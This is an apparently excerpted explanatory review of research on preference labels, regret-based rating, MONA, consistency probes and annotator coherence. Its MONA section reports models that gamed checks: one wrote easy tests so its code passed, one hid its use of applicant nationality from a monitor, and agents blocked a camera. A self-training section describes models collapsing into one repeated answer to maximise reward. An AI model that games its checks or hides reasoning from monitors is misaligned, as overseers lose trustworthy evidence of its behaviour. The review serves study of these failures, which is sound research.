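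For most chatbot data, the choice between the two formulas makes no difference. They give identical predictions when both segments start from the same point, run to the end and involve no chance, and two finished answers to one prompt normally meet these conditions. The predictions differ when annotators judge unfinished reasoning, or an agent whose actions have uncertain effects.

### What annotators assume about the system's abilities

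Regret measures an action against what a perfect agent could do next, but the system in training may make mistakes. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) imagine a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one inland. A perfect driver should take the cliff road, but if an annotator prefers it for that reason, a trained car that steers slightly badly may go over the edge.

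They therefore replace the perfect agent in the regret formula with whatever agent the annotator has in mind. In their simplest example, a safe option is worth 0, and a risky one leads to a further choice between winning 10 points and losing 10. An annotator who expects perfect play will prefer the risky option. But if the trained agent picks the losing move 60% of the time, the risky option is worth −2 on average.

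Dandekar and colleagues tested this with simulated annotators and a small grid containing a goal and two cliff squares. Each agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, and each annotator assumed a value for that share, which could be right or wrong. The table gives the average reward after training.

| Share of random moves the annotator assumes | Agent makes 0% | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
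|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result for three of the four agents, but some errors did much more harm than others. Assuming perfection in an agent that made 30% of its moves at random lost only about 0.4 points, whereas underestimating a perfect agent lost between 4 and 6. These results don't support telling annotators to expect poor moves by default.

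They also ran an experiment in which people compared clips from a driving simulator, one fast and one cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers analysed 46 participants in each group, using only answers given with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash leaned more towards cautious driving than those who had seen the car drive well. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who watched nothing.

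A foresight rating thus combines an opinion of the answer with a forecast about the system. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling annotators about the system's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of rating. Either would make the annotators' forecasts more accurate without revealing the results of the answers they judge.

### Regret in language models

People reading half a solution to a maths problem have to imagine how it will continue. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, use this as an argument for training language models on regret. For a reasoning step o, their score is

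regret = −α × [log(π*(o) / π_ref(o)) − D]

where π* is the best policy, π_ref the starting model and α a constant. The logarithm is the one DPO uses. D is new, and measures how far the policy that wrote the rest of the solution is likely to stray from the best policy after this step. A promising step therefore earns less credit if its author tends to go wrong later.

With a model of four billion parameters, the method had a length-adjusted win rate of 55.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests, compared with 32.9% for DPO. But KTO, which learns from separate good and bad labels instead of pairs, beat the method on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, by 63.9% to 60.1%, and on the MATH benchmark by 67.4% to 65.5%.

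The results show that regret can be a useful training objective, but they are weak evidence that people judge by regret. Kim and colleagues built their general preference data synthetically from the outputs of four language models. For mathematics, they paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, so those labels were based on outcomes. A developer can evidently use the regret formula and still use outcomes to determine which answer is better.

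### Replacing results with an overseer's forecast

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) go further and keep the results of an action out of its reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action that maximises

reward now + expected future rewards

Their method, which *MONA* introduces under the full name Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the future rewards with a forecast:

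reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer, either a person or another model, estimates how useful the action will be later and rewards it immediately. Nothing that happens afterwards changes that reward.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more actions together earn a high reward that none would earn alone. Ordinary training can reinforce an innocent-looking early step because of the reward it makes possible later. With MONA, the early step earns a high reward only if it looks useful to the overseer in its own right, so she doesn't have to recognise the hack.

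Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. In the two language-model tasks, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards influenced earlier steps. In one of these, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but easy tests, and its code scored well on them but badly on a separate, thorough set. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the thorough ones.

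In the other, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it made better decisions than anyone could without knowing nationality. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality, which confirmed that it was using the forbidden information. The MONA model did about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

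The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training began, so the monitor's penalty may not have taught it to hide what it was doing. In one run, they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, and the model still didn't mention it.

The third task was a toy world in which an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera monitored it. Agents that optimised far enough ahead learned to block the camera and score twice, but MONA agents did not.

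### Why results in the approval bring the problem back

Farquhar and colleagues then changed the source of approval in the loan task. Instead of asking for a forecast, they had a frozen copy of the model complete the decision and used its score. The summaries soon conveyed nationality again. Simulating consequences instead of waiting for them can therefore restore the problem that MONA is meant to remove.

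This is the most direct evidence for keeping results out of ratings, but the outcome measure in that task was deliberately designed to reward decisions that followed nationality, which the developer did not want. If the score had reflected only what she cared about, learning from it would have done no harm. The experiment is therefore mainly relevant to cases where the developer can check some of what she wants but not all of it.

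Such cases are common, because people rarely write down everything they want. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) give the example of a traffic system that is rewarded for the average speed of cars and could score well by keeping other cars off the motorway. They keep the hand-written reward but add a correction learned from preferences between the trained agent's behaviour and that of a trusted reference policy. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, this did at least as well as learning a reward from preferences alone, and needed far fewer comparisons. The preferences came from a simulation of the true goal, however, so the test assumed a judge who can tell from the whole episode that the traffic is bad, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the judge can't.

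Researchers set up all these environments so that an agent could pass the check without doing the job. The experiments show that training on a checkable result can teach a system to do this, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens in commercial training.

### What MONA gives up

Silver and Sutton object that ratings given in advance limit how well an AI can perform, and MONA has the same limit. In 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have great difficulty producing such a move, though they still expect it could surpass human performance.

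MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as an answer that flatters the user. Developers have to choose steps short enough for the overseer to judge. They can also compromise by using the results of the next few steps in training and a forecast for the rest. In the camera world, including more steps tended to improve performance but made the agent more likely to block the camera.

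Because of these drawbacks, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, which they think developers can usually monitor and correct. They would reserve it for systems whose strategies people can no longer understand, or for cases where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable.

### When the overseer is wrong

MONA removes a system's incentive to influence later rewards, but not its incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making an action look more useful than it is. Better forecasters may not help. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who uses a prediction market to judge the loan summaries. Traders might notice the concealed nationality, correctly predict that the model will score well, and so lead the overseer to approve what she wanted to prevent.

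An honest forecast can also be wrong. In the camera world, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the forecasts and found that agents could still do well if training looked somewhat further ahead. But a false belief, unlike random noise or luck, does not tend to cancel out over repeated trials. An overseer who underrates spaced tests, like the raters in the Spanish example, will withhold approval every time, and the students' exam results will not correct her because they never affect the reward.

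To find such mistakes, a developer could record the overseer's forecasts for many decisions, preferably decisions made by people or other systems, and compare the forecasts with what happened. She could then use the results to correct the overseer without rewarding the system in training for any particular outcome. But she would need outcome evidence to know whether she could trust the overseer's forecasts.

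## Whether coherent labels can still be wrong

An overseer's forecasts can be coherent and still be wrong, and the same may be true of any set of labels. This problem arises only for labels that can be true or false, such as whether a solution is correct or which treatment works. For these labels, coherence is useful to a developer only if coherent labels tend to be accurate.

### What coherence rules out

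Suppose an annotator compares every possible pair among four answers and picks the better one each time. She makes six choices, so there are 64 possible sets of choices. Forty of them contain a cycle, and the other 24 are transitive, one for each way of ranking the answers. If the answers have a true order, only one of the 24 rankings matches it. Three others get a single comparison wrong, and one gets all six wrong. On average, the 24 rankings get half their comparisons right, which is no better than tossing a coin for each pair.

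With ten answers, transitivity rules out all but about one in ten million of the possible sets of pairwise choices, but it still allows more than 3.6 million rankings.

Every ranking has an opposite that is just as coherent. If we reverse every choice, a set without cycles still has none, and an annotator who repeated her answers still repeats them. The Bradley–Terry model fits the reversed data exactly as well if we change the sign of every score. We therefore cannot distinguish a perfect judge from one who is always wrong by testing only the coherence of their comparisons. We need other information, such as an observed outcome, a known answer or, in ICM, the meaning of "harmless" that the model has learned.

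Coherence can let us infer more comparisons from the same outside information. If a reliable test shows that A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, transitivity implies that A beats C, A beats D and B beats D. If the test got all three results backwards, these inferred comparisons would also be wrong.

Incoherence proves that some labels are wrong, as long as the questions have right answers. If the answers being compared have a true order, every cycle in an annotator's preferences contains at least one mistake. Similarly, an annotator who gives opposite answers to the same yes-no question must be wrong once. If she is asked each question twice and contradicts herself on 20% of them, at least 10% of her answers are wrong. Perfect consistency, however, would not guarantee that her answers are right.

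### Consistent guesses about authors

Wen and colleagues showed five people pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the correct answers were known. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent, but only 60% accurate on 100 test pairs and 53.8% on another 48. These samples are small, so the annotators may have done little better than guessing.

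The consistency rule required only that if post A was more likely than post B to have been written by a man, B was not also more likely than A. Anyone who makes one choice per pair will satisfy it.

A Llama model using labels that ICM found under the same rule reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 80.5% using true labels. The human labels and ICM's were equally free of contradiction but led to very different accuracy. The model had evidently learned more in pretraining about how men and women write than the annotators knew.

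### Searching a model for what it knows

Before ICM, researchers had tried to use consistency to extract true answers from a model even when its output is false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, reasoned that truth has a structure that few other features in a model would share. For example, a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a feature with this structure without using any correct answers.

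CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and runs both through the model. It records the activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally on the way to an output. Then it subtracts the average for all the "Yes" copies from each "Yes" copy, and does the same for the "No" copies, so that the added word itself matters less. Finally, it fits a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true. The probe has to minimise the average over all questions of

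[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities it gives to the two copies. The left-hand term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The right-hand term penalises hedging, because otherwise a probe could answer 50% to everything and get a perfect score.

| p(yes) | p(no) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.01 |
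| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 90% | 1.45 |

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment to balance their answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues filled a prompt with wrong answers, one model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

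The top two rows of the table have the same loss, so CCS cannot determine which side means "yes". Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both readings and reported the higher accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could in principle identify the "yes" side. For example, "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" is false. Reversing all the labels would make it true while making "cats are mammals" false, which is a contradiction. Adding logical checks like this can therefore rule out a simple reversal, but not a consistent set of false beliefs.

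Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that reversal was only a small part of the problem. A probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters. It gives the "Yes" copy a probability of 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and gives the "No" copy the opposite. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero. They also proved, for a slightly corrected loss, that we can make any probe sort the questions however we like without changing the loss, by replacing each probability p with 1 − p on the questions where the probe's classification differs from the one we want.

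These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. A real probe is a simple formula and may be unable to count letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on a 70-billion-parameter model. In one, which tested whether CCS could tell positive film reviews from negative ones, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. In many of its 50 runs, CCS instead learned to identify the added word perfectly.

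In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, Alice sorted texts by topic but always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The probes classified new texts on which she had not given an opinion. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies, but did well on other topics.

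Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most and does not use consistency. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would have. This suggests that CCS owed little of its success to consistency and mostly found whatever stood out in the activations.

More consistency rules would exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but probably not Alice's opinion. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Those beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth, so Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to mistake them for the model's own knowledge.

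Wen and colleagues designed mutual predictability partly to meet this criticism, and ICM beat CCS by 77% to 67% on maths, 91% to 63% on common misconceptions and 68% to 53% on helpfulness. But if every prompt included Alice's opinion, labels that all matched her opinion would also be predictable from one another. ICM still depends on the intended concept being the easiest one for the model to apply.

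### Harder tests for unsupervised methods

ICM did well on datasets with roughly balanced labels, objective answers and no feature that stood out more than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that lack each of these advantages.

They did not test ICM itself. The closest method they tried was bootstrapped prompting, an alternative that takes less compute and feeds a model's own predictions back to it as examples. They also tested CCS, PCA and a probe trained on correct labels for an easy task (comparing the sizes of numbers), which they hoped would carry over to harder tasks. None of their methods fine-tuned the model, whereas the large-scale version of ICM does.

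In a test of conspicuous features, Llama models received a correct and an incorrect solution to each of many school maths problems. When the prompt added that a professor favoured one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation in one of the solutions changed most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and an unusual verb tense by less than two. The professor's opinion probably had a larger effect because it stood out more to the models.

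They also used political statements whose truth was unrelated to whether they leaned left or right. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method labelled mostly by leaning. When it asked whether the statements were factually correct, nearly every method still labelled mostly by leaning. A developer who had only these labels could easily mistake consistent labels of political leaning for labels of truth. When the prompt asked which news comments were sexually explicit, the labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity at least about as closely as they tracked explicitness.

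Unbalanced data had a less predictable effect. CCS and PCA did worse when they learned only from correct maths solutions, as expected, but did as well as usual or better when they learned only from incorrect ones. Canavan and colleagues found the second result surprising and did not explain it.

A more practical test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy piece of malware. The researchers measured how often a method ranked a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. It was not trained on the command sequences, so their imbalance could not affect it.

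The last challenge mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to the opinions. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from the maths. This share is 50% if a method treats both kinds of claim alike and approaches 100% if all the opinions get the same middling score. No method reached 60%, although some were good at ranking the maths solutions. A supervised probe, trained with correct labels for the maths and a target of one half for the opinions, did much better, so the model's activations evidently contained the distinction that the other methods missed.

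Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. They pooled the scores of up to 256 probes, hoping that at least some had found the right concept, and they combined unsupervised methods with correct labels from the easy task. Only pooled PCA probes tracked factual correctness better than political leaning. But on the mostly safe command sequences, neither remedy scored above 0.75, and neither fixed the overconfidence about opinions.

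The researchers admit that mixing maths with politics is unrealistic, and they also added features themselves for some other tests. They did not test ICM, so the results give reason to expect that it would struggle with such data but do not prove it. Their main worry is that developers would most want to use these methods where they have no correct labels, and so might not notice a failure.

### Agreement as a training reward

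ICM normally chooses its labels before training begins. Some researchers instead reward a model throughout training for giving consistent answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model write 32 solutions to each maths problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if it reached the most common final answer and 0 otherwise. They trained the model on these rewards and repeated the process with new problems.

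The method can work because a model's wrong answers often differ from one another. If a model reaches the right answer 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer will almost always win the vote. Rewarding agreement then has nearly the same effect as rewarding correctness. But if the model is right 30% of the time and makes the same mistake 45% of the time, the mistake will usually win, and training will make it more common.

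At its best, early in training, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model got about twice as many test problems right as it had before training. On two of the three training sets, its best score matched that of a model trained on the true answers.

On the third, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of what training on true answers eventually achieved. It then collapsed while the reward rose sharply. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. The reward measured how consistent the model's answers were, so a model that always gave the same answer earned the highest possible reward without solving anything.

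The collapse also happened on one of the easier sets after longer training, and a larger Qwen model collapsed on DAPO too. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, a small Llama model showed a similar but milder rise and fall.

Some of the early improvement may have little to do with agreement. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded models for being confident in the words they wrote. They compared this with majority voting and random rewards, using a Qwen model and five sets of maths and science questions.

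| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 50.2% |
| Random | 52.8% |
| Agreement with the majority | 55.9% |
| Confidence | 57.7% |

Random rewards produced nearly half the gain from majority voting. Qwen models may be a special case. Wen and colleagues suspect that benchmark questions leaked into the models' pretraining data, which would help explain why even random rewards improve their scores. But Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence rewards also helped other models. On a set of American competition problems, these rewards raised a Llama model's score from 22.1% to 33.9%, while rewarding it only for using the right answer format raised it to 26.5%. In most of these tests, they trained and tested the models on the same questions, though without showing them the answers.

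Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid the collapse. One was to stop training at the right time by checking accuracy on 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers. Another was to take all the majority votes from the original model before training, which kept training stable and gave about the same accuracy. ICM resembles this safer method, although a policy can still exploit a reward model trained on ICM's labels.

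Training only on the easiest third of DAPO also worked, even when the researchers identified the easy problems by how often the model's answers to the same problem agreed. The model reached about the same accuracy as training with true answers on the full set, and it did not collapse within three passes through the data. But its answers soon agreed about 90% of the time, which left little to learn from, and the researchers say it might still collapse with more training.

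*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, describes later safeguards. One method, Co-Rewarding, also checks for agreement across related questions and uses a second model that changes more slowly. Another, TTRL-Guard, is meant to intervene before a wrong majority takes hold. According to the survey, these methods reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers and provides no independent guarantee that they are correct.

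### Forecasters whose probabilities fit together

The best evidence for coherence as a guide to accuracy comes from forecasting. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wanted to assess forecasts before the outcomes were known. They gave sets of logically related questions to forecasters built on eight language models. If a forecaster gives both main American parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone could bet against both forecasts and be sure of a profit. The researchers used this guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency.

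They then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score on questions whose outcomes were already known. The questions came from forecasting sites and news articles. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Consistency check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
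| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question changes nothing | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A or B) is neither too high nor too low | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rules in the top two rows were a much better guide than the simpler ones, perhaps because they are harder to satisfy without knowing anything. A forecaster that always says 50% never contradicts itself when someone rewords or negates a question, but it breaks the rule in the top row because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

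The combined measure predicted accuracy about as well as the models' error rates on a broad test of knowledge did. Those error rates had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few forecasters and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlations therefore don't show that making a forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate.

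They tested that separately by adjusting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used to correct them, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 60% chance, changing both to 50% removes the contradiction without adding information about the event. Consistency can help us choose between forecasters, as it did in the human studies that Mellers and colleagues review, but it becomes less informative once someone optimises for it.

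### When coherence is informative

How much consistency tells us depends on the kind of mistakes a judge makes. Suppose an annotator answers yes-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and her mistakes are random slips. When the same question returns, she gives the same answer with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. For someone who is right 60% of the time, the figure is 52%. A developer could therefore work backwards from the rate of agreement a to the accuracy p:

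p = ½ × (1 + √(2a − 1))

This formula assumes that the annotator is right more often than not. Someone who is right only 10% of the time would also agree with herself 82% of the time, which is the reversal problem again. It also assumes that her mistakes on the two occasions are independent. An annotator who believes that antibiotics cure colds will make the same mistake every time, so we can't infer her accuracy from her consistency.

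The checks also have to be hard to pass by accident. Choosing one blog post from each pair shows almost nothing, whereas conditional probabilities that fit together are fairly good evidence of a forecaster's skill. Even a demanding check loses much of its value if a model was trained to pass it. For labels that come from a model, the developer also needs reason to think that the concept she wants is the one that stands out, which it wasn't for the political statements.

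She can test this on a sample of examples whose correct labels she knows, but the sample has to suit the task. About 174 problems were enough to detect the collapse on DAPO because the drop in accuracy was widespread. If only one command sequence in 100 is malicious, a random sample of that size will contain about two malicious ones, and a method that labels everything safe will score about 99%. To test whether her labels can identify malware, she would need to find or create more malicious examples.

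## How coherent human preference data are

Few preference datasets let us check whether annotators are coherent, because they rarely show one person the same answer twice. Survey research gives some reason to doubt that they are, even though coherence seems the easier requirement to meet, since an annotator only has to agree with herself. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. He concluded that they had no settled opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

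Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that developers should check for non-attitudes before deciding how to combine annotators' judgements. They looked for non-attitudes in two datasets that contain enough near-repeats. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored from 0 to 100 how harmful various requests to a chatbot were.

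### Similar requests with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues found near-repeats using a small language model that turns each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar lists. They measured similarity on a scale that reaches 1 for identical requests, and kept pairs above 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. The same person's scores for the two requests differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

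The PRISM figure overstates how often people contradicted themselves, because the search matched requests rather than answers. The requests were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the answers were also identical in only 65 of those. In the other 70, people gave different scores to different answers, which is what developers ask annotators to do.

The 19.9% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other numbers. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, from 43,933 pairs, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also report an average gap of 23.7 points across all pairs. If only a fifth of the pairs were 15 or more points apart, those pairs would have to differ by about 60 points on average to produce that overall average, but the exact repeats they examined differed by about 35.

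The 673 comparisons in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of requests. The researchers judged that three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and that in the other four, one request was more harmful. Those four pairs supply 392 of the comparisons, so a difference in scores was often correct. The three equivalent pairs are a better test of coherence. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of their comparisons, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

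The effect of wording depended on the topic. For two questions about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied, 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart. For two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24.2% did, and one person scored them 100 and 0. But a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. One reactor request was about ignoring alarms and the other about maximising power. People scored the request about alarms 15 points higher on average, so some of them may have seen a real difference, which again raises Broome's question of which options count as the same.

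### The 44 exact repeats

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person scored the same answer from the same model to the same request more than once, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. One person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by what they thought had gone wrong. They called 25 non-attitudes, because they couldn't think of any preference the scores might express. In 14, they thought the person had constructed a preference on the spot. For instance, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. They attributed four to confusion or inattention, such as a score of 47 for an answer that merely repeated the question. They classed the last case as a real but unsettled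 opinion.

These cases illustrate instability but don't show how common it is. The researchers selected them because the scores differed, so anyone who scored a greeting at 90 every time was left out. They also used the type of content to classify the cases, so the fact that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes is not independent evidence. And they did not require the earlier conversation to match. One person scored a polite reply to a thank-you at 100 and then at 50, which might make sense if the chatbot had been less helpful before the second reply.

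Both datasets record scores, whereas most reward models learn from choices between two answers. An annotator in a generous mood might add 20 points to every answer without changing her mind about which is better. A shift of only five points could reverse her choice between two close answers and still pass the 15-point test. Psychologists have also found people who choose A over B but give B the higher score. We therefore can't convert these percentages into a rate of reversed choices. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

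### Dropping the inconsistent annotators

Their most striking result is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme in which she had scored at least five requests, they calculated

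inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of her scores

where variance measures how widely scores spread around their average, and the random sets are as large as the theme. A ratio near 0 means she scored everything in the theme alike. A ratio of 1 means her scores within the theme varied as much as scores picked at random.

Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. The researchers then simulated having five annotators judge each request, with the majority deciding whether it scores above 50. Drawing the five only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. It is unclear whether the 18.6% figure counts only the 17 changes, which would imply about 91 requests, or all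 28, which would imply about 150. If it counts all 28, removing the inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts.

More seriously, the ratio can penalise careful judgement. Suppose two annotators each score five requests about self-harm and five harmless requests about business. Two of the self-harm requests ask for methods, and three ask how to help a friend. The first annotator scores every self-harm request at 100 and every business request at 0. Her ratio for self-harm is 0, which counts as perfectly consistent. The second gives 100 to the two requests for methods and 0 to all the others. Her ratio for self-harm is about 1.7, which Ghafouri and colleagues would read as pronounced instability, although she has followed one clear rule.

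In this example, the stricter annotator also has the higher average score (50 versus 20), so consistency and severity could be linked even if no annotator is unstable. A person who scores every request near the top of the scale has little room to vary. Dividing by the variance of her own scores corrects for that, but not for a person who reaches the top only on sensitive topics.

The flips don't show which verdict was right either, because nobody compared either set with independent evidence of harm. If the strict annotators are overcautious, a developer who keeps only their scores will train a model to refuse harmless questions. The researchers also don't report how many verdicts would change if they dropped a random half of the annotators. With five people per verdict, chance matters a good deal. If 55% of all annotators consider a request harmful, a majority of a random five will still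 call it harmless 41% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or reweighting annotators in this way produces better reward models. They also point out that no consistency check can detect when annotators understand a criterion differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting and a third practical. Each may repeat her own scores exactly, but the developer would still be pooling three different judgements under one name.

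The data also have a narrow base, since *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the harm scores, relied on annotators in the United States and requests in English. The evidence shows that some people's scores change a lot with wording or for no visible reason, but we can't use it to estimate what share of ordinary preference labels would change if annotators saw the same items again.

### How often judges produce cycles

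For data made of choices, a more direct test of coherence is to count cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A judge who compares three answers in pairs makes three choices, with eight possible results. Two of these are cycles, so a judge who chooses by coin toss produces a cycle in 25% of triples on average.

We can also work out what to expect from a judge who has a definite ranking but slips at random. If she gets each choice wrong with probability e, a cycle occurs when she misjudges only the best answer against the worst, or when she gets only that comparison right. The probability is

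(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

A slip rate of 10% therefore produces cycles in 9% of triples, and a slip rate of 50% gives the coin-tosser's 25%.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) measures cycles for language models that judge answers, which developers often use in place of annotators. Three models compared long answers to questions that call for an explanation. The slip rates in the table come from the formula above, not from the paper, and assume that the cycle rates cover all triples.

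| Judge | Triples with a cycle | Slip rate that would produce this | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 5% | 69.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | 14% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | 19% | 68.3% |

That assumption may be wrong. Jahan and colleagues describe some triples as untestable. If a judge prefers B to both A and C, for example, no choice between A and C can complete a cycle. Excluding such triples from the total raises the coin-tosser's rate to a third. Also excluding triples in which B loses both comparisons raises it to a half. Jahan and colleagues don't state which total they used. Gemini's rate is about three-fifths of the coin-tosser's if all triples count, but less than a third of it if both kinds are excluded. GPT-4o does much better than chance whichever total is used.

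On these questions, the more coherent judge was hardly better at predicting what people prefer. GPT-4o produced less than a third as many cycles as Gemini but agreed with people only about one percentage point more often.

Jahan and colleagues do not report a cycle rate for people, and most of their data could not provide one. They assembled 1.3 million human preferences from existing collections, the largest of which draws on Reddit and Stack Exchange. That collection counts a comment as preferred to an earlier one if the later comment ended up with more votes. Vote totals put all the answers to a question in order, so these labels can't form a cycle, however inconsistent the voters were.

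### Testing for a single ranking plus noise

A few cycles are compatible with one underlying ranking, since anyone can make occasional mistakes. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether such mistakes are enough to explain the cycles in language models' choices. They had seven models compare every pair among 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, American cities by population, and radioactive isotopes by half-life. They repeated every comparison with four wordings of the instructions and with the items in both orders.

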